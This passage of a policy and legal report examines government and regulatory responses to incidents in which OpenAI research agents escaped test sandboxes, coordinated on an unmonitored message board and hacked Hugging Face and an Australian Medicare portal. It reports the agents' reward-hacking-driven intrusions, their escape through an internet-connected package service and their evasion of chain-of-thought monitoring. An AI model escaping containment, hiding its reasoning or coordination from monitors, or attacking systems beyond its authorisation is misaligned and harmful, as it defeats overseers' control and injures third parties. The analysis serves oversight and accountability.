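| Proof | Would it release the logs? Did it restrict the outside investigators? | It pointed to its own reports and those of the investigators |

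The House members' questions about prevention went back to February 2026. OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework grades models by their dangerous abilities and prescribes safeguards for each grade. According to the House letter, OpenAI released a model that month that it rated high risk for hacking, but without the safeguards against misbehaviour that the framework prescribed. OpenAI said its reason was that the model could not act independently for long periods, but acknowledged at the time that it had no robust test of that ability. If this account is right, OpenAI relied on an assumption it could not reliably test, five months before its agents worked independently for days.

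OpenAI replied to the House members on 31 August. Two days later Casar called the answer insufficient. He said OpenAI had not told the members how it had classified the July models under its framework, when it had done so, or who had decided. He also said it had not released the instructions and scoring incentives it gave the models, or named any law enforcement or government agency with which it had shared information about the breach.

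Blumenthal also raised two detection issues that went beyond July. Outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had communicated for weeks on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about the posts by June. Blumenthal also asked why the company had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September although it considered the model "less monitorable". OpenAI's best monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, so they will catch less if a newer model does more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

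California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI could therefore decide for itself how much to tell Americans about other incidents, although the EU's AI Act has a separate reporting duty. Blumenthal had asked for a list of every escape and unauthorised action, and had cited an OpenAI employee's remark, originally reported by Time, that related incidents had been "happening for a while". In its August reply, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote earlier "training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but did not describe or count them. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from those two months, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This partly answered Blumenthal's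 request.

The most productive dispute was about evidence. OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate but set the conditions. Casar wrote that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the first message board in May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had allowed data from a single week. On either account, the investigators could not establish when the problem began or how far it had spread. They had also used AI in their analysis and warned that they could not rule out errors in it.

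OpenAI deserves some credit because most of the damaging facts come from its own reports, and a company has little reason to invent evidence against itself. Hawley complained that it had "redacted many important details", but a full public account of how the agents broke in could help others repeat the attack. Releasing the logs publicly, as Casar demanded, has the same drawback because they contain credentials and working methods of attack. Senator Chris Van Hollen made a more practical request. He asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to the information they need to assess its models, which would let government investigators read details that should not be public. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the senators by pointing again to the company's "extensive investigation" and detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach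 of AI startup* (2026).

Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act the year before. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026) explains that the bill would require developers of advanced systems to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying them. The model mainly responsible for the July breach was never meant for release, so a rule that takes effect at deployment would not have covered it unless "deployment" included use inside the company. The voluntary scheme in President Trump's June order would not have covered it either if OpenAI shared models only when it was preparing to release them.

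### The Medicare breach

In late September Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had also broken into a government website. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June the agent hacked the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had been slow to disclose it. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agents may have compromised three other government systems.

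Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). He also said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The government began an urgent review (Sandle, *Australia’s Medicare AI incident exposes growing challenge of controlling autonomous agents*, 2026).

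The delay damaged OpenAI's position more than the intrusion did. The company told Hugging Face about its role on the day it made the connection, but Australia waited about three months after the breach to hear. A fair judgement of the delay depends on when OpenAI discovered the breach. In their letter of 10 August, House members had asked how often OpenAI's internal agents had gone outside their authorised boundaries in the past year, and how many of these events the company had disclosed to governments or affected organisations. If OpenAI already knew about the Medicare breach, a complete answer by the 24 August deadline would have included it, a month before Albanese's speech.

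Like OpenAI, the Australian government moved slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses officials' emails and text messages to show delays and worries in Canberra. Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, asks how ready government systems are for more capable agents and who is responsible for protecting them. The government ran the portal, so it was the operator in this case. If an agent that nobody had aimed at Australia could get into non-public files, a criminal targeting them might have done so too. By June, Australia's financial regulators had already told banks and insurers to prepare for faster attacks, and the government can reasonably expect its own agencies to do the same.

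Australian law puts its main reporting duties on the victim of an attack. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, an operator of critical infrastructure must report a cyber incident within 12 hours if its impact is significant, or within 72 hours if it is less serious. The Act applies mainly to companies and other operators outside the federal government, so it probably doesn't cover a federal statistics portal. Under the Privacy Act, an agency or company that holds personal information must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause them serious harm. That duty would apply to the portal only if the non-public files could identify patients or doctors.

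Neither law was written for a case where a developer's agent enters someone else's system without permission. Both were written on the assumption that the victim would be the first to know, but here the developer was in a better position to know and had no clear duty under either law to tell anyone. By November the government was planning tougher rules, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown*. A useful rule would require developers to notify both the system's owner and the national cybersecurity agency within a fixed time after discovering such an intrusion. The 12-hour and 72-hour deadlines that already apply to operators would be an obvious starting point.

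Such a rule would be hard to enforce against a company in California, because the Australian authorities might never hear of a breach the company failed to report. Australia has some leverage, since OpenAI sells its products there, and penalties for late reporting would at least give the company a reason to look through its records.

### Safety promises and the FTC

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act under existing consumer protection law. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of that law, in an inquiry it had begun that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, which makes it more forceful than a senator's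 letter. Later that month, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

The FTC has no specific rules for testing AI. Its main power is to enforce a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

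In a deception case, the FTC judges a company by its own promises. The agency would have to prove that customers got less than the company had led them to expect, but not what level of safety is adequate. If a developer tells customers that it tests dangerous models in isolation, monitors them and stops when its safety policy requires, the FTC can compare these claims with internal alerts, staff messages and records of who decided to continue. The House members' question about the Preparedness Framework would be important in such a case, as would OpenAI's records of 27 June, when on-call staff decided that the test could go on.

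A case about the July breach would still be hard to win. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products' operation. The FTC would have to explain why a promise about internal tests mattered to someone choosing a chatbot. An unfairness case would not require a broken promise, and the agency has brought such cases over poor data security. But the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the agents took only limited data from Hugging Face. For a first violation of the general ban, the FTC usually obtains an order about future conduct rather than a fine, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order.

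The inquiry also risks encouraging companies to promise less, because a detailed safety framework gives the FTC more statements to check than vague principles do. Consumer protection law therefore works better when another law requires developers to publish specific commitments.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, locked away the research model and delayed its most advanced training. In August it began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all trial-and-error training and all tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also announced stronger isolation between research computers, and training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. Researchers and security engineers are now called in for the most severe alerts, and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes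 that the alarm is false.

These changes did not immediately solve the problem. In September another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes further measures. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to test the barriers continually. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it reviews each model before moving it from research to internal use and again before release.

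Removing live internet access addresses an important weakness of the July arrangement. The sandboxes were supposedly offline, but they relied on a package service that was connected to the internet, which gave the agents an indirect way out.

The halt system's faster switch would not have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test and chose not to, or from 8 to 19 July, when nobody knew there was anything to stop. The monitoring requirement and the 30-minute rule are more relevant, because the first makes it more likely that someone notices a problem and the second makes stopping the normal response when the evidence is unclear. But the 30-minute rule depends on how staff rate an alert, and on 27 June they might not have considered theirs severe.

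The safety case could be the most valuable change for a regulator. To make one before the July test, OpenAI would have had to write down why it believed the sandbox would hold, what evidence supported that belief and what would invalidate it. When staff discovered on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of the package service, a reviewer could have asked whether the argument was still valid. So far, outsiders have only the company's description of its new system, which is relatively weak evidence. They would learn more from the safety cases themselves and from a record of how often reviewers rejected one.

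### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety researchers and policy analysts had warned for years that such incidents were coming. Six days later Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that the hack had been "just a matter of time". Both pieces appeared after the breach, when it is easier to remember the warnings that came true than those that did not. General predictions that AI will escape control also do little to help a company decide whether to run a particular test.

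More specific evidence existed beforehand. Developers have known for about a decade that AI systems find unintended ways to score well, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's example is an old experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. By 2026 the company was investing heavily in finding and blocking such tricks. In July it gave hacking tasks, some of them perhaps impossible, to models it had trained to be persistent, with fewer safeguards than usual. That combination naturally led to attempts to cheat by hacking. The agents' behaviour in May and June had already shown that this could happen in practice.

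By 5 July, a careful developer could have anticipated that an agent would get out and interfere with someone else's computers. OpenAI describes the breach as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would divide up the work, trade stolen credentials and keep going for days. But foreseeability depends on the kind of harm, not its scale. The argument that OpenAI should have foreseen the harm is weaker for the Medicare breach, which happened in June. The events of July cannot count against OpenAI there, and the alert of 27 June probably came too late to matter. The remaining evidence is the knowledge that agents cheat and the forbidden internet access of late May, which one team had seen and others had not understood.

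OpenAI's later improvements do not by themselves prove that its earlier precautions were inadequate. A developer may add a safeguard because it was careless before, or because it has learned something that nobody knew. US courts generally do not accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. The federal rules of evidence bar this use, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. They allow other uses, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it.

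OpenAI's improvements to isolation took substantial engineering and delayed its research, so the company can argue that nobody would have demanded them before the breach. It cannot easily argue this about the improvements to monitoring, because it already monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents but had not extended the system to these tests. Filters that block hacking would have spoiled the test's measurement of hacking ability, but a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm would have left the result largely intact. The monitoring gap existed before the breach, so it is direct evidence of how much care OpenAI took at the time.

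OpenAI reports that the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitor after the breach, specifically to recognise the behaviour found in its investigation, so the version that existed in July would probably have performed worse than the estimate suggests. An investigator could settle this by running the older version on the July logs.

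## The European Union's AI Act

Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, a company that develops one of the most capable general-purpose models (a "provider") must look for "reasonably foreseeable" harm before it happens. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand to see what the provider found. Members of Congress, by contrast, had to ask OpenAI by letter what it had foreseen, with no guarantee of an answer. Lawyers disagree about whether a provider's duties cover a model that breaks out of a test before its release, as OpenAI's research model did in July 2026.

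### What makes a risk systemic

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the model's reach or "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, public security, public health, safety or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on the model or use those products.

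The risk must be specific to the most advanced models, so a danger that older and cheaper models also pose probably falls outside the definition. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in June, that eight other models could produce the same exploit, would therefore carry legal weight in the EU. The risk must also be able to spread, which excludes a fault in one company's chatbot. A model's ability to write working exploits easily meets this requirement, because every customer of the model gets that ability and the exploits work on software that many organisations share.

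The words "reasonably foreseeable" allow the Commission to act before an attack. They also spare developers from planning for kinds of harm that no careful actor could have anticipated. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but it does define reasonably foreseeable misuse of an AI system, and includes misuse that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Lawmakers were thinking of products rather than agents in a laboratory, but a developer whose agents coordinate through a message board can't easily claim that nobody had thought of AI systems influencing one another.

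The definition combines the public safety frame, which covers health, safety and public security, with the economic one, which covers the effect on the market. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble, gives examples that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to "public and economic security". The definition's references to fundamental rights and society as a whole go beyond all three frames, because they bring in discrimination and damage to elections. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, similarly combined safety and economic concerns when she presented a cybersecurity plan in July. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she warned that flaws which AI turns into weapons can endanger "our infrastructure and society". She said a major vulnerability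 can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while an AI model needs only computing power to find one.

Article 2 preserves the member states' powers over national security and exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (as amended in July; reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exemption depends on the system's purpose, regardless of how serious the harm is. If a foreign state used a commercial model to shut down a Polish power station, Poland's security services would deal with the attacker, but the Commission could still ask whether the model's developer had assessed the risk of such an attack.

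A model normally falls under these rules if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the threshold creates a presumption, and that the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

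### A provider's four duties

The duties themselves are in Article 55, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* they took effect on 2 August 2025.

A provider must first evaluate its model with standardised, up-to-date methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The provider must document the results.

It must then assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. *Article 55*, RGPD's copy of the provision, covers risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. The word "development" matters a great deal in the dispute about testing.

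The provider must also track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The law, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires this "without undue delay".

Finally, the provider must keep the model secure, because a thief could run it without its safeguards. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists this duty as ensuring an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

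All four duties fall on the developer. Other EU laws, such as DORA for banks, cover the organisations that an attacker might use the model against.

Most of the detail that Article 55 omits is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The article itself contains no test score, deadline in days or list of safeguards. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act. If it follows neither an approved code nor a European standard, Article 55 requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

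### From a hacking test to a release decision

The Code's safety and security chapter centres on two documents. The Safety and Security Framework sets out how the company will assess risks and decide which ones are acceptable. The Model Report explains why a particular model is safe enough to release and describes the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer be true. The Model Report is close to a safety case, although the Code doesn't use that term.

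Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence. Cyber offence means helping people carry out large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model could, for example, automate the discovery of flaws or the writing of exploits.

| Step | What the developer does about cyber offence | What it can show afterwards |
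|---|---|---|
| Identify | Describes how harm could come about, such as a criminal group breaking into many hospitals through one shared flaw | Written risk scenarios |
| Analyse | Studies past attacks and tests the model on simulated networks and real software flaws, trying as hard as a capable attacker would | Test methods, results, estimates of likelihood and severity |
| Compare | Checks the results against risk tiers it set in advance, and leaves a safety margin | The tiers and the reasons for the margin |
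| Reduce | Trains the model to refuse, filters requests, gives vetted defenders access first, protects the weights | Tests of the safeguards and of its own security |
| Decide | Releases the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable | The Model Report |
| Monitor | Looks for misuse after release and reassesses when something changes | Incident reports, an updated Model Report |

Suppose the developer's lower tier is the ability to take over a small, weakly defended network, and its higher tier is the ability to take over a well-defended one. AISI's results would put Mythos Preview in the lower tier. A newer version of the model succeeded twice as often as the first, so a developer that had tested only the first would need a safety margin wide enough to cover the improvement. If the risk were unacceptable, the developer would have to hold the model back, restrict access or add safeguards,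 and then assess the model again. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, which is the kind of staged release that the Code recommends.

The Code's weak point is that each developer chooses its own risk tiers and safety margin. Two companies could therefore reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both follow the Code. The Commission can challenge a tier that looks too lenient, but it has no common scale for judging it.

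The Code is stricter about warning signs. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that near misses appear nowhere in the Act but three times in the Code. Signatories must use information about near misses when they identify risks. They may also have to update a Model Report because of near misses, or reassess their whole framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they had reached the internet in May and taken over a package service by early July. Both events look like near misses in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July without a reassessment, it would have some difficulty explaining how that complied with the Code it had signed.

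### Is a break-in during a test a serious incident?

Article 3 defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined and that industry has complained about them.

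The part about critical infrastructure is narrow. The term comes from a 2022 directive and covers assets necessary for an essential service, such as energy, water, banking or digital infrastructure. The disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. A blackout that engineers repair in two days could be very expensive for a country and still not qualify, unless it killed or badly hurt someone or seriously damaged property.

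The Hugging Face breach caused no deaths or injuries. OpenAI's agents copied private code, but nothing made public suggests that they permanently stopped an essential service. Serious harm to property is arguable if copying code counts as harming it. An infringement of fundamental rights is probably easier to argue. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so if the stolen credentials or repositories contained information about people there, the intrusion may have involved a breach of data protection law. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether they contained such information.

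Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office, so the Commission did not have to argue that it met the definition of a reportable incident. Another company might dispute whether an incident meets that definition.

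The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had also filed a serious incident report about the abandoned German wiki on which its agents had been posting messages. Hennis finds it hard to fit the episode into the definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account identifies a breach of fundamental rights law. OpenAI might still have reported it because, under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and because the company had just acknowledged that it needed to disclose more. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when the report arrived or which provision it relied on. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew of the episode for weeks before they made it public, so the date would help to show whether the company met the "without undue delay" standard.

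The Code removes some of the doubt for signatories. They have five days to send a first report after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so on this timetable its first report was due by 25 July. A developer that has not signed the Code could rely on the Act's narrower list and looser deadline.

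Hennis also notes that one of the Code's suggested methods for monitoring a released model, checking public forums and software repositories for patterns of use, might have caught the wiki earlier. Outside researchers found the posts, which suggests that OpenAI either wasn't looking there or didn't act on what it saw.

### Two readings of the research exemption

Even a breach that meets the definition may fall outside the Act. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", which is a poor fit for a company that builds models to sell. Article 2(8) is more useful to OpenAI and Anthropic because it excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a matching exception for research and prototyping.

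Developers read this wording as excluding OpenAI's model from the Act. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates only models on the EU market, not the research that precedes their release. OpenAI never meant to release the model that caused most of the damage, and it was measuring that model's hacking ability, which is testing in the ordinary sense. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers raised this objection as soon as the Commission's inquiry became public. The objection also has a sensible policy basis, because a developer has to let a model attempt dangerous tasks to find out whether it can do them, and companies may test less if testing carries more legal risk.

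The Commission's reading starts from Article 55, which mentions risks from development. Lawmakers had little reason to include these if everything before release was exempt. Recital 110 adds that systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model", and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 start that lifecycle at the beginning of the main training run. Under the guidelines, later versions that the company builds on the same run are part of the same model. So if OpenAI's research model shared its initial training with a product already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that OpenAI was testing a regulated model. The argument would be simpler for GPT-5.6 Sol, or for the Claude model that broke into three organisations during Anthropic's tests, if either was on the market at the time.

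A further argument for the Commission, that the exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions", looks less promising. The agents did operate on real servers, but Article 3 describes such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sandbox.

The other argument concerns internal use. The Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system for the developer's own use. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act could therefore cover a powerful model that a laboratory keeps for its own staff. The argument is weaker for a test in California, because Article 3 refers to a developer's own use "in the Union".

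On the wording alone, OpenAI has the better case for a research model that shares nothing with its products, and the Commission has the better one for any model already on sale. Virkkunen is more confident, and said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If a court disagreed with her, the most dangerous stage of a model's development, when developers test its full abilities with safeguards removed, would fall outside the one law that requires them to assess foreseeable risk.

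### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or take it off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

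To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Deciding whether a company was negligent raises the question of reasonable care again, at the end of a process that foreseeability shaped at the start. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its requests.

Procedural rules in force since 10 August, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), give the Commission far better access than OpenAI allowed its invited investigators. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it appoints an outside expert, it considers whether that person had a contract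 with the developer in the previous 12 months.

The same rules give the developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and let it see the evidence behind them. In an emergency, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious harm and the Commission has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. Anthropic received no such finding when the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to its models in June.

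The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and they supervise several of the best-funded companies in the world. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives them some help.

### Questions in October, investigations in December

On 31 July, two days before the Commission's new powers took effect, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). OpenAI had such tools but had not applied them to the test that went wrong. The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande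 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the Commission's page *AI scientific panel*. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin reports that the requests covered evaluation by outsiders, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

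Virkkunen didn't name any companies, but on 14 October Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The AI Office also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). If they had, the Commission's case could be stronger, since the Act concerns risks at EU level.

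On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open in December or January. Its sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, so it had not accused either company of breaking the law.

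If the Commission does go ahead, the timing of the breaches will be a problem. Both companies' breaches came to light in July, when the duties in Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from its end. That limit doesn't settle whether the Commission can punish conduct that predates the penalty, and OpenAI and Anthropic would certainly argue that it can't.

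A case about the release of GPT-6 Astra would avoid much of this difficulty. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, after the powers took effect and while considering it harder to monitor. By then the company knew that its agents had escaped repeatedly, cooperated without permission and broken into other organisations. Loss of control had been on the Code's list of compulsory risks for more than a year. The Commission could ask for Astra's Model Report and check whether OpenAI had taken the summer's events into account when it decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. The research exemption would be little help to OpenAI in such a case, because Astra was on sale.

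## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois define an AI risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition comes from California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, and the other two states copied it almost word for word. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, doesn't specify how much harm makes a risk systemic. Fixed thresholds help developers predict what the law covers, but they exclude breaches as serious as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

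### What counts as catastrophic

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or release of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm on that scale. The Act doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". The model need not be the only cause of the harm, so a risk can meet the definition even if the victim had left an old flaw unrepaired.

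The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

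A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The Act also excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source that is not a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, that other models could do the same, would therefore not fit this exclusion.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks, protect model weights and use outside assessors. Before releasing a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. About every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This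 duty can cover a model like OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. An incident is critical if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or if someone is hurt or killed because a model escaped control or an outsider gained access to its weights. It is also critical if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

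The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could have made it reportable. OpenAI's agents used a message board that the company wasn't monitoring, which isn't clearly deception. California would also have had to show that the danger of a catastrophe had materially increased.

### Criminals who use a model as a tool

The cyberattack clause probably does not cover a criminal who uses a model as a tool. The words about human oversight describe the model's "conduct", which includes cyberattacks and the other listed crimes. A hacker who asks a model for exploit code, runs it and decides what to do next is supplying the human intervention. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the clause as covering attacks "without meaningful human intervention". The weapons clause supports this reading, because it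 covers a model that merely assists a person, and lawmakers could have used the same wording for cyberattacks.

California's Attorney General could argue for a wider reading, in which "oversight" means supervision by someone trying to keep the model safe, because supervision by an attacker protects nobody. The Act's opening findings support this reading, since they mention both malicious use and malfunction and list AI-enabled hacking as a concern. Courts must also interpret the Act liberally. The wider reading makes sense as policy, but the text requires only that the overseer be human.

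The 2025 espionage campaign would probably fall outside the clause because people approved its main steps. The attack in Mexico falls outside it more clearly, since the attacker did some of the hacking by hand. The clause would probably apply if a criminal gave a model one objective and left it to do the rest, as the UK's AI Security Institute does in its tests. Attackers will have less reason to supervise models as the models improve, so the clause should cover more attacks over time. Still, it makes little sense to exclude an attack because the criminal checked the model's work carefully, when those checks may make the attack more damaging.

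The gap also affects what a developer must do before an attack. SB 53 requires a framework only for catastrophic risks, so a developer could lawfully leave out hacking by criminals who stay in control of the model. OpenAI's framework covers hacking anyway, but if OpenAI broke a commitment on hacking, it could argue that the commitment went beyond the framework the law requires.

### From reasonable care to published promises

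In 2024, the California legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which did not become law. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harm", to be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, to have a yearly independent audit. Critical harm included at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried out the attack itself or gave a person precise instructions for it.

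Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. CCIA, a technology trade association, attributes the veto in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Critics also objected to its fixed computing-power threshold, arguing that it could eventually catch routine models while missing smaller ones that became dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 has the same weakness, though the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

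After the veto, lawmakers concentrated, with good reason, on what developers should disclose. In 2024 there was little agreement on what reasonable care with a frontier model involved, so a developer might have learned what the law required only by losing in court. The leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks, so lawmakers could make these compulsory without writing a technical standard. The state also knew much less about frontier models than the companies did. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill, but their "trust but verify" approach became the basis for SB 53.

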